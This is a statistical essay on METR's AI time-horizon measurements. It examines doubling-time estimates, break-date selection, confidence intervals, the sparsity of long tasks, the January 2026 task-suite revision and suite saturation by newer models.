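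If the true doubling time were a steady seven months, 95% of such seven-model samples would yield fitted doubling times between 4.5 and 16 months. A result of four months would be surprising, but 4.5 months, close to Greenblatt's 135 days, would be just within the range expected from chance. These ranges depend on the assumed scatter. If the scatter were 0.3 doublings instead of 0.5, the range for the four-month estimate would be 3.4 to 4.9 months, which would be much harder to reconcile with a steady seven-month trend.

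### Choosing the break after seeing the data

The formula assumes that the analyst fixed the period in advance, but people began to discuss a 2024 change because growth since then looked fast. Any noisy series has stretches that are steeper than the rest, and someone who picks the steepest and tests it as though the dates had been given will find too many breaks.

An analyst who tests ten possible break dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 40% chance of at least one if the tests were independent. Tests of neighbouring dates use mostly the same models, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

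The remedy is to include the search for a break date in the test. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, does this for two other measures of progress. The researchers scanned all possible break dates and recorded the largest F statistic, which measures how much a break improves the fit. They then ran the same scan on 3,000 artificial series, each made from a single straight line plus resampled scatter. For one measure, they found a clear break in December 2025. For the other, the largest F was 7.2, on the same date, which would normally have counted as significant if they had fixed the date beforehand. But 12% of the artificial series, which had no break, produced a peak at least as high, so they kept the single line. To calculate an interval for the first measure's doubling time after the break, they chose the break date again in every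 bootstrap sample, so that the interval would include uncertainty about the date.

The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. On the first suite, METR's doubling time is 196 days for all years, 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. On the revised suite of January 2026, the last two figures are 131 and 89 days. A real acceleration would produce this pattern, but so would starting the trend line at a low point, and early 2024 was one. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and 14 months later GPT-4o had reached only 9.2 minutes, a pace of one doubling in 18 months. A trend line that starts in early 2024 includes the faster growth that followed but leaves out the slow period before it. Over both periods, from GPT-4 to o3, the horizon doubled every 185 days on average, not far from the long-run figure of 207.

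### Errors that models share

The standard-error formula also assumes that the models' distances from the line are independent, but in METR's data they are not. A shared error distorts the slope when it affects only part of the range. For example, if tasks of one to three hours happen to be easy for their length, every model whose horizon falls in that range looks better than it is, and those models tend to have been released around the same time.

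In the illustrative example, suppose the true doubling time is seven months throughout, and an error of this kind adds half a doubling to the last two models' horizons. The fitted doubling time then drops from 7 to 5.5 months in the 14-month sample, and to about 6.7 months in the six-year sample. Running the same tasks more times would not reveal the error, and neither would testing the next model if its horizon fell in the same range.

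There is some evidence of such unevenness lower on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that task length predicts difficulty well across the whole suite but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes. Where a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult than a five-minute one, a small gain in ability can move the horizon a long way. They conclude that jumps within this range should be interpreted differently from jumps elsewhere. The best models passed through much of this range in 2024, from 9 minutes with GPT-4o to 29 with the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of that year's fast growth may reflect the uneven scale. This does not explain the growth in 2025, when the best models' horizons were already above 30 minutes.

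The trend line includes only record-breaking models, which adds another dependence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 122 minutes, with an interval of 59 to 252. That is statistically almost indistinguishable from GPT-5's 138 minutes, but only GPT-5 is included. A model whose horizon is overestimated by chance is more likely to set a record, and later models must then exceed that estimate to be included.

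### A faster trend, a jump or noise?

The most thorough case for a real change is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It used four measures: METR's horizons on the revised suite, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models, checked how well each curve predicted the models of the following months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. This reduces some of the risk of hindsight, because a curve that bends only to fit noise should predict later models badly.

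On three of the four measures, including METR's, a single straight line since 2023 predicted worse than faster-growing alternatives. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They showed a one-time jump and growth two to three times as fast as that of other models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier of its index had risen by 14 points a year since those first releases, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

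This split is less open to the objection about break dates, because it follows a known change in how developers build models. But the researchers chose it after the fact, and several other curves did nearly as well on any one measure. Epoch AI therefore says that the data are not enough to determine the new rate precisely. Its method for ranking the curves, which checks whether leaving out individual data points changes which curve ranks first, is approximate and not a formal significance test.

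Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the speed-up, because it works best where a program can check the answer, and all of METR's tasks have that property. WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not concentrated on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a real change. If reinforcement learning is the cause, the faster pace may be largely confined to programming, mathematics and similar work.

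The same explanation gives a reason to expect a slowdown. While reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute, developers could scale it up many times over at modest cost. Once that share is large, reinforcement learning compute can grow no faster than the total. On this view, the doubling time should drift back towards seven months in 2026 or 2027, though METR's latest figure, from November 2026, is 3.6 months.

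The timing fits less neatly. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its own index to April 2024, five months before any reasoning model came out, and a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024. METR's data also contain an early jump, with the horizon doubling from 9 to 18 minutes between GPT-4o in May 2024 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. Either developers were already getting results from new training methods before they released reasoning models, or the data are too sparse to date the change to within half a year. The two accelerations also differ in size, since a 40% acceleration shortens a seven-month doubling time to five months and a 90% acceleration shortens it to 3.7. The two measures don't confirm each other independently, because they score many of the same models on similar kinds of problem.

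*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* illustrates the limits of what the horizons alone can establish. Adding METR's older models to those on the revised suite produced a visible kink that was hard to fit with a single smooth trend. Even so, a straight line scored about as well as three more flexible curves. The comparison did not include a line with a break, so it did not test for the kink.

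In August 2025, it was still reasonable to read the data as steady growth plus noise. Growth after o3 had been close to the historical pace, and the faster average depended on a few models and a convenient starting date. On 19 November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max added support for a single jump at o3, since it implied a doubling time of 247 days since then. A month later, METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 lowered that figure to 137 days.

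A longer period of fast growth is much harder to attribute to chance. In the illustrative example, 12 models over 20 months, closer to what METR had by the end of 2025, would narrow the range for a four-month doubling time to 3.4–4.9 months, or 3.3–5.0 with the scatter estimated from the data. A steady seven months is far outside that range, even if shared errors and the choice of starting date widen it considerably. The evidence from late 2025 therefore favours a real speed-up over noise, but the new doubling time remains uncertain by a month or more in either direction. The evidence also depends partly on Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon had an interval from under two hours to 21 hours.

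## Late 2025: too few long tasks and wide confidence intervals

METR measured a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on its first task suite, with a 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours). The lower end is about the measured horizon of Grok 4, a model more than four months older. In a December 2025 statement, reproduced in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR explained that the suite had too few long tasks to rule out the upper end. It added that a true horizon above 20 hours would be surprising, based on its experience with the model and on other benchmarks.

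METR meant the rest of the interval literally. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the model's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. If horizons double every four months, the gap between those values is about three and a half months of progress.

Unlike GPT-5's, the interval is also lopsided, extending by a factor of 2.6 downwards and 4.4 upwards.

### Why the interval stretches upwards

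Only 14 of the 170 tasks in the first suite took eight hours or more, and none took more than 30 hours. METR had human baselines for six of those 14. METR sets the length of all seven RE-Bench tasks at exactly eight hours, so at most seven tasks were longer than that.

To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. For Claude Opus 4.5, it had plenty of the first kind but few of the second. The model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes and its 50% horizon was 289 minutes, which implies a slope parameter of about 0.58. On a curve that flat, the predicted success rate on a 30-hour task is still about one in four, so the suite ended before the curve came near zero.

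METR can still fit a curve, but the horizon then depends heavily on the slope. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, and the analyst has to work out from the slope where its success rate drops to 50%:

| Slope parameter | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.16 | 3.3 hours |
| 0.86 | 5.0 hours |
| 0.56 | 11.9 hours |

Making the slope steeper by 0.3 divides the horizon by 1.5, while making it flatter by 0.3 multiplies the horizon by 2.4. The bootstrap produces both kinds of error. When it draws long tasks that the model solved, the curve flattens and the horizon rises sharply, because there are no even longer tasks to limit it. When it draws long tasks that the model failed, the many shorter tasks that the model solved limit how far the horizon can fall.

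METR attributed the flat curve to the model's unusual success on longer tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. Maximum likelihood penalises a failure by the logarithm of its predicted probability. The penalty is 6.9 for failing a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9%, compared with 0.7 for failing one at 50%. A flatter curve reduces that penalty but raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. According to a comment on METR's December statement, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved every task shorter than a minute, and Claude Opus 4.5 did not. This may partly explain why GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes, despite a much shorter 50% horizon.

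### Which tasks carry information

Most of the suite's 170 tasks provide little information about any one model. A model with a five-hour horizon is expected to solve a one-minute task, so its success adds almost nothing to the estimate. Results on tasks near the horizon are more informative because the model could either pass or fail.

Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which is the square of how strongly the expected result responds to the unknown quantity, divided by the variance of the result. On METR's logistic curve, a small change in log h changes the success rate p by βp(1 − p) times as much. The variance of a single pass or fail is p(1 − p). The information that one task gives about log h is therefore

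(βp(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = β²p(1 − p)

The next table applies this to a model with a horizon of 289 minutes and a more typical slope of 0.86.

| Task length | Predicted success rate | p(1 − p) | Information, relative to a task at the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 289 minutes | 50% | 0.25 | 100% |
| 58 minutes | 80% | 0.16 | 64% |
| 22 minutes | 90% | 0.09 | 36% |
| 9 minutes | 95% | 0.0475 | 19% |
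| 83 seconds | 99% | 0.0099 | 4% |

A task with a success rate of 95% or 5% gives about a fifth as much information as one at 50%, because the information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, argues that the 82 tasks of under four minutes in METR's enlarged suite are so easy for a leading model that they add almost nothing to its estimate.

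Information from independent tasks adds up, and the standard error is one over the square root of the total. With n tasks at the horizon, where p(1 − p) is one quarter, this gives

SE(log h) = 2 / (β√n)

With 14 tasks and a known slope of 0.86, the standard error is 0.62 on the natural-log scale. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 1.22, and e^1.22 is about 3.4, so the 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by 3.4 to the estimate multiplied by 3.4. With 56 tasks, the factor is about 1.8. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the standard error, so halving it again would take 224 tasks.

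The real interval for Claude Opus 4.5 also averages a factor of 3.4 in each direction, but the match is partly a coincidence. Tasks further from the horizon add some information, which narrows the interval. The model's flatter curve widens it, because information is proportional to the square of the slope, β². With a slope of 0.58, 14 tasks at the horizon would determine the horizon only to within a factor of six. METR also has to estimate the slope from the same tasks, which widens the interval further.

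#### Why more attempts help little

METR could cheaply run each model on the same tasks more often, but the results seldom change between attempts. METR's figures for GPT-5, with a third of the tasks near its horizon always solved and a third never, imply a correlation of about 0.67 between two attempts at the same task, if the remaining third came out even on average. The standard formula for correlated samples then gives the number of independent tasks that m attempts at one task are worth:

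m / (1 + 0.67(m − 1))

Six attempts at the same task provide as much information as 1.4 independent tasks, and more attempts can't raise that figure above 1.5. The table shows how this affects the confidence interval, again with a known slope of 0.86.

| Tasks at the horizon | Attempts at each | Interval, factor in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 14 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 14 | unlimited | 2.7 |
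| 56 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 224 | 1 | 1.4 |

Single attempts at 56 tasks give a much narrower interval than any number of attempts at 14.

### The 14 tasks behind the 2025 comparisons

Over 2025, the longest measured horizon rose from about one hour to nearly five. *How to game the METR plot*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in December, objects that only 14 tasks in the first suite were between one and four hours long. (These are different tasks from the 14 that took eight hours or more.) The post argues that so few tasks can't support large conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive, whether China is catching up with the United States, or how good an individual model is.

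To see how much a single task could matter, suppose a model's horizon depended only on 14 tasks of about the same length, and the model solved seven of them. With a slope of 0.86, one more success would lengthen its horizon by 40%, and two more would nearly double it. The real effect is smaller because tasks of other lengths also constrain the curve.

The tasks in this range are also similar. Most concern cybersecurity or machine learning, and METR has published short descriptions of their topics. A developer that trained its models heavily on such problems would lengthen their horizons, even if the models got no better at other software work. The post does not claim that developers do this to improve their place on METR's chart, since they have other reasons to work on these skills. A model that is weak in cybersecurity may also fail several of the tasks together, so the 14 tasks provide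 less evidence than 14 independent ones would.

Success rates are correspondingly uneven across bands of task length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the six between two and four hours, most of which were security contests. By one commenter's reading of the results in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of those between four and 16 hours. The logistic curve METR fits cannot rise with task length, so it smooths over this dip.

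#### Small differences in score

The post also argues that the horizons add little information beyond the models' overall scores. It recovers the same exponential trend from only each model's overall success rate, the distribution of task lengths and a fixed slope of 0.7. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* gives the overall scores as 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. The three models' horizons were 94, 138 and 289 minutes, respectively.

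The differences in horizon are this large because the suite's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, a span of nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would raise the score by only about six percentage points. An error of a few points in the score therefore produces a large error in the horizon.

A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replied that the exponential trend does not come from the logistic curve, because scores have risen at a roughly steady rate on tasks whose lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Almost any reasonable curve would therefore give the same pattern. Another commenter had tested this by estimating the success rate at each length using only tasks of similar length, and keeping every length at which the data were compatible with 50%. The overall trend was similar, but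 the intervals were somewhat wider. METR's intervals are narrower because the logistic fit also uses tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon to estimate it, which helps only if the curve has roughly the right shape.

#### What the reply defends

Other commenters replied that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of data and similar trends in other datasets, not only on the tasks that mattered in 2025. This defends the long-run trend well, because an error in the latest horizon hardly changes it. But as someone objected in a further comment, the AI industry had changed so much that people wanted to know the recent pace, and there was no good measurement of it. Estimates of the pace in 2025 do depend heavily on the few tasks of one hour or more. One commenter, judging by eye from success rates in each band of task length, thought Claude Opus 4.5 was one or two months ahead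 of the trend, whereas its fitted horizon put it four and a half months ahead.

Comparisons between two models are somewhat firmer than their separate intervals suggest, because both models take the same tasks. A METR employee says this in reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, and adds that the differences between models are generally significant. But with only 14 tasks, a difference has to be large to be significant. Suppose a new model solves three tasks that its predecessor failed, and fails none that its predecessor solved. If the two models were equally capable, and each difference was equally likely to favour either, all three would favour the same model one time in four. It would take six such tasks to bring that chance below 5%. Kwa thinks it is pointless to ask whether a model is just behind the leader, 10% ahead or 20% ahead.

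### Why long tasks are scarce

The obvious remedy is to add long tasks, and METR had more than doubled the number of eight-hour tasks by January 2026. Progress is slow partly because people have to do each task too. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that a single baseline for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Nguyen and Fithian count about four attempts per task, typically. At that rate, going from 14 tasks to 56 would cost a minimum of about $67,000 in wages if the new tasks took eight hours each, and about $1.3 million if they took 160.

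Recruiting people may be harder than raising the money. Lee doubts that METR could recruit many experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, since many would have to leave their jobs. Designing and checking the tasks also takes researchers' time. One commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, answering a question addressed to METR's staff, said that even the incomplete set of baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench had taken several researcher-years.

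Many baseline attempts yield no usable time. Kwa and colleagues had 558 baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench, of which 286 succeeded. On longer tasks, the success rate was often below half. When they applied their own method to the baseliners, they got a human time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early. Even so, METR may need to pay for several eight-hour attempts to get one completed baseline.

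METR had no baseline for some of the hardest tasks. Rein told AXRP that one of these was probably a task that requires finding two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for computing digital fingerprints. As far as Rein could remember, METR had only estimated how long this task would take.

The need for automatic scoring rules out many other candidate tasks. A program can easily check a ten-line function, but *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks* observes that eight hours of programming usually involves design choices that are harder to score, and that a month's work often includes talking to the people who will use the result. It is also hard for a program to judge whether code will be easy to maintain. METR could have people grade the work instead, but that would make each model more expensive to test.

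Kwa adds in his note for METR that developers train their models extensively on automatically scored tasks, so METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers do to avoid overestimating how well models do real work. Long tasks can also become too easy while they are still being built. By the time METR and Epoch AI finished a set called MirrorCode, models had apparently solved part of it, and it turned out to be less representative than METR's existing tasks.

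### Horizons at 99% reliability

A 50% success rate is too low for much practical work, and Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take roughly 300 varied tasks in each band of task length.

Showing at the usual 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 independent tasks, even if the model passes them all. A model with a true success rate of 99% would pass that many in a row about 5% of the time. A model that fails one task in ten has a 23% chance of passing all 14 of the tasks between one and four hours long, so a perfect score on them could not reliably distinguish 90% from 99%.

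Extending the fitted curve does not solve the problem, because the result depends heavily on the slope. For a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the formula gives a 99% horizon of 83 seconds with a slope of 0.86, but under seven seconds with the slope of 0.58 implied by Claude Opus 4.5's results. Measuring a 99% horizon would also require very short tasks, which METR says are harder to design and time reliably.

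The tasks must also be almost free of errors. If 2% were broken or unfairly scored, no model could score above 98%, and Kwa points out that every model's estimated 99% horizon would then be zero. Error rates this high are common in benchmarks. Lee reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. Claude Opus 4.5's results are a reason for caution, since its 50% horizon was two-thirds longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's but its 80% horizon was shorter.

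## January 2026: a revised task suite changes the trend

On 29 January 2026, METR replaced its first task suite, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The models were the same, so any change in their horizons had to come from the way METR measured them. The release therefore tests how much the trend depends on the choice of tasks. The estimated doubling time for the years since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so the trend over that period depends on the tasks a good deal.

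### What METR changed

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR needed longer tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. All the new tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks only after the first paper. Of the revised tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. METR usually removed or revised a task because its description was confusing, its scoring contained an error, or there was an easy way to earn the score without doing the work.

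The change was larger for recent models than it appears from these totals, because both suites include 66 SWAA tasks that leading models since GPT-4 have almost always solved. Without those, TH1 had 104 tasks and TH1.1 has 162, of which 73 are new. METR revised as many as 53 of the other 89.

The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human baselines for only five of the 31, compared with six of the 14, and estimated the lengths of the others.

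### The new doubling times

| Models included | TH1 (95% interval) | TH1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using TH1 horizons for models before 2023 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2023 is about 20% shorter on the new suite. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but the number of doublings per year rises by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8. The horizon therefore grows by a factor of 6.9 a year instead of 4.6.

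That is a bigger shift than analysts have found by reanalyzing the same tasks. For example, when ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The choice of starting year still matters more than the choice of task suite.

On TH1, growth since 2023 was still compatible with the long-run rate of 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months, because the interval ran up to 211 days. On TH1.1 the interval stops at 161. Someone who looked only at the newer suite would conclude that growth since 2023 had been faster than the long-run average, while someone who looked only at the older one could not be sure. (That alone would not settle whether the speed-up is real.)

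### How the trend became steeper

For example, GPT-4 1106, which OpenAI released in November 2023, did worse on the new suite than on the old one, while GPT-5, released 21 months later, did better.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min |
| GPT-5's horizon as a multiple of GPT-4 1106's | 16 | 59 |
| Doublings in 21 months | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Implied doubling time | 5.2 months | 3.6 months |

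These two models had the largest changes in METR's list, so comparing them overstates the revision's effect. If we instead compare the first GPT-4, from March 2023, with Claude Opus 4.5, the revision shortens the implied doubling time only from 5.6 months to 5.0.

A line through several models shows the trend more fairly. METR lists old and new horizons for six models that set records when they came out: the two versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A straight line through those six gives a doubling time of 172 days with the TH1 horizons and 137 days with the TH1.1 horizons, nearly the same drop as METR found. The next table shows how the doubling time changes when only some of the models are switched to their new horizons.

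| Models with TH1.1 horizons | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 172 days |
| Only the four from 2025 | 161 days |
| Only the two versions of GPT-4 | 145 days |
| All six | 137 days |

About three-quarters of the steepening comes from the two versions of GPT-4. The trend since 2023 is faster on the new suite mainly because METR lowered its estimates for the 2023 models, and less because it raised those for the 2025 models. The trend line that starts in 2024 also starts lower, because GPT-4o's estimated time horizon fell from 9 minutes to about 5.

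These horizons are in or near the 2-to-30-minute range, where task length predicts difficulty poorly, so they depend heavily on which tasks METR includes. Nguyen and Fithian kept the same tasks but replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Some horizons between 2 and 15 minutes then moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

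The long-run doubling time stayed the same mostly because of how the trend line is fitted. Lowering the first GPT-4's horizon steepens a trend that starts in 2023, because that model is at the left-hand end. In a trend that starts in 2019, the model is near the middle, so the change lowers the line but hardly affects its slope. The earliest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, have the most influence on the long-run slope, and METR carried over their old horizons. The match between the two long-run figures is therefore weak evidence that the long-run trend would hold on different tasks. METR adds that the combined points fit a straight line slightly less well than the old ones.

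### Fewer models and new software

METR made two other changes at the same time, and either could have shifted the trend. One was to re-estimate only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. The others were no longer available, would have needed large changes to the scaffold, or had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. The shorter list cannot be the main cause of the faster trend, because the six-model calculation uses the same models on both suites and gives the same drop.

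METR also switched the software in which it runs the models. It had used Vivaria, which it built itself in 2023, and moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the two effects, METR ran three models on both sets of tasks in both programs. Their horizons, in minutes, were as follows:

| Model | TH1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1 tasks, Inspect | TH1.1 tasks, Vivaria | TH1.1 tasks, Inspect |
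|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The software makes almost no difference on the new tasks. On the old ones, GPT-4o and o3 scored higher in Vivaria, and the gap was statistically significant in a task-by-task comparison. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold happened to suit those two models.

The table also gives a rough split of the change in trend between the new tasks and the new software. Between GPT-4o and o3, which came out 11 months apart, the implied doubling time was 101 days with the old tasks and the old software. Changing only the software reduces it to 91 days, changing only the tasks reduces it to 79, and changing both reduces it to 74. For this pair, changing the tasks had about twice the effect of changing the software. METR's judgement that the software accounts for a relatively small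 share seems right, though the share is not negligible for GPT-4o.

METR ran the first GPT-4 on the new tasks in Vivaria, shortly before OpenAI withdrew the model, so Inspect did not contribute to the 35% fall in its horizon.

A curve-fitting mistake, which METR corrected on 3 March, affected both sets of January figures. METR had penalised steep slopes more strongly than it intended. According to its March note on modelling assumptions, this tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. That would have made the doubling times somewhat too short. The mistake probably explains little of the difference between the two suites, because it affected both.

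### Could chance explain the difference?

The new estimate of 131 days is inside the old interval of 129 to 211, but METR warns against taking this as evidence that the two suites agree. The interval shows how much the estimate would vary if METR assembled an entirely new suite of the same kind. TH1.1 shares 155 tasks with TH1, and estimates from two suites that share most of their tasks should be much closer than estimates from suites that share none.

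Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, also points out that the two releases are not independent replications. Although they share few attempts (1,707 of more than 24,000 on the new suite), new attempts at an old task add little information.

A rough calculation shows how much the overlap matters. If an estimate behaves like an average over independent tasks, and two suites of n₁ and n₂ tasks have s tasks in common, the correlation between their estimates is

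ρ = s / √(n₁n₂)

and the standard error of the difference between them is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ·SE₁·SE₂)

On a logarithmic scale, METR's intervals for the doubling time since 2023 imply standard errors of about 0.126 for TH1 and 0.104 for TH1.1. The estimates themselves, 165 days for TH1 and 131 days for TH1.1, differ by 0.234 on that scale. Without the SWAA tasks, TH1 has 104 tasks (n₁) and TH1.1 has 162 (n₂). The overlap between the two suites (s) depends on whether a revised task counts as the same task.

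| Assumption | Tasks in common | Correlation | Gap, in standard errors | Chance of a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suites share nothing | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 15% |
| Revised tasks count as new | 36 | 0.28 | 1.7 | 9% |
| Revised tasks count as the same | 89 | 0.69 | 2.5 | 1% |

The percentages are only a guide, because the doubling time is not really an average over tasks and the calculation ignores task families. The right answer is probably somewhere between the last two rows, since a task with a corrected time estimate has changed less than one with a new definition. Chance is a less plausible explanation than it appears from the old interval, but it remains possible. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and hence a slightly different underlying trend.

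### Narrower intervals for the strongest models

The new suite brought the precision that METR wanted. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated horizon changed little, from 289 to 320 minutes, but the interval around it narrowed. The upper end fell from 21 hours to about 12, or from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, and the lower end rose from just under two hours to just under three.

The whole interval shrank by 40% on a logarithmic scale. The number of long tasks more than doubled, which should shrink the interval by about a third if those tasks determine the horizon and the standard error falls with the square root of their number.

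Estimates for other models gained less precision. The top of GPT-5's interval is 4.1 times the bottom on both suites, and GPT-4 1106's interval became slightly wider. The interval for the doubling time since 2023 narrowed by 17%, close to the 20% one would expect from the increase in task families, which Zhao counts as rising from 50 to 79.

METR bought part of the extra precision with long tasks whose lengths it had only estimated, and the intervals do not show that cost.

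### What population do the tasks represent?

Adding tasks reduces the error that comes from a small sample, but it doesn't help if the old and new samples represent different populations. Two pollsters who draw voters at random from the same electoral roll are estimating the same number, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, one of them made a mistake. METR has no comparable list of all software tasks to draw from, so its old and new suites could give different results without either being wrong.

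Nguyen and Fithian make the dependence explicit in their definition of a horizon. They start with a task distribution D, which says how common each kind of task is, and define a model's success curve as

p(t) = the average chance of success on tasks of length t drawn from D

Without D there is no average to take, and a different D can give the same model a different horizon.

A different mix of tasks can also change the doubling time. Suppose that software work consists of two kinds of task, and that models' horizons double every four months on the first kind and every eight months on the second. Suppose also that the horizons start out equal and the success curves are equally steep. On a suite with equal shares of both kinds at every length, the overall horizon doubles every 5.3 months. If three-quarters of the tasks are of the first kind, it doubles about every 4.6 months at first, and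 the doubling time then drifts towards four months. Both figures are unbiased for their own mix of work, and a larger sample of the same mix would only confirm each one.

METR has published principles for choosing tasks, for example that they should require research and software engineering skills, but no strict rule for which tasks to include. Many different suites would satisfy these principles, and each could show a different trend. METR considers TH1.1 enough of an improvement on TH1 to justify a slight change in the quantity it estimates. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported longer tasks, which changed the mix of tasks again.

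The way METR chooses tasks could also affect the slope. Kwa writes in his note for METR that the organization mostly makes tasks models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years, and he acknowledges that this could introduce selection bias. If designers keep the tasks that current models fail, those models will score low for tasks of that length, and models released a year or two later will seem to have improved especially fast. METR has not shown that this happened with the 73 new tasks, though the lower horizons for GPT-4 would be consistent with it.

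Repairs to scoring errors may explain some of the change. An error that rejects correct answers hurts strong models most, because weak ones would have failed anyway. Repairing such errors would raise GPT-5's horizon and leave GPT-4's about where it was. To that extent, the steeper trend would be a more accurate measurement of the same thing. METR reports only the combined effect of additions, removals and repairs, so readers cannot separate the two explanations using the published figures.

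METR's March note ranks the task distribution as the most important source of uncertainty in the horizons and treats it as already included in the confidence intervals. The intervals account for random sampling of tasks from one population, but not for a change in the population they are drawn from.

This problem also affects people who use METR's numbers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI-driven research, needs a growth rate for time horizons. It uses the 131-day doubling time instead of the 196-day one, arguing that the years since 2023 better match the period in which researchers have been using frontier AI. Its uncertainty range for that rate corresponds to METR's interval of 107 to 161 days, which excludes TH1's central estimate of 165 days for the same years.

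## February to May 2026: models reach the end of the task suite

The enlarged suite gave METR a usable estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, but its tasks were too short for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR added Opus 4.6 to its results page on 20 February 2026, three weeks after releasing TH1.1. In an interview with Lee, METR's Joel Becker recalled the first estimate as about 14.5 hours. On 3 March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours.

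Even the lower figure was twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Lee argues that the interval was too wide to tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical artefact. Becker thought that adding or removing a single task might have changed the first estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

METR already described the new suite as "nearly saturated" in its progress report for December to February. When a benchmark such as MMLU saturates, scores cluster just below the maximum. A time horizon has no maximum, so saturation widens its confidence interval instead.

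The suite was thinnest where the strongest models needed it most. Of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five took 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, a news report from May. Adding the count of very short tasks from the April 2026 critique that called for a bigger benchmark gives the following breakdown:

| Task length | Tasks in TH1.1 |
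|---|---|
| Under 4 minutes | 82 |
| 4 minutes to 8 hours | 115 |
| 8 to 16 hours | 26 |
| 16 to 30 hours | 5 |
| Over 30 hours | 0 |

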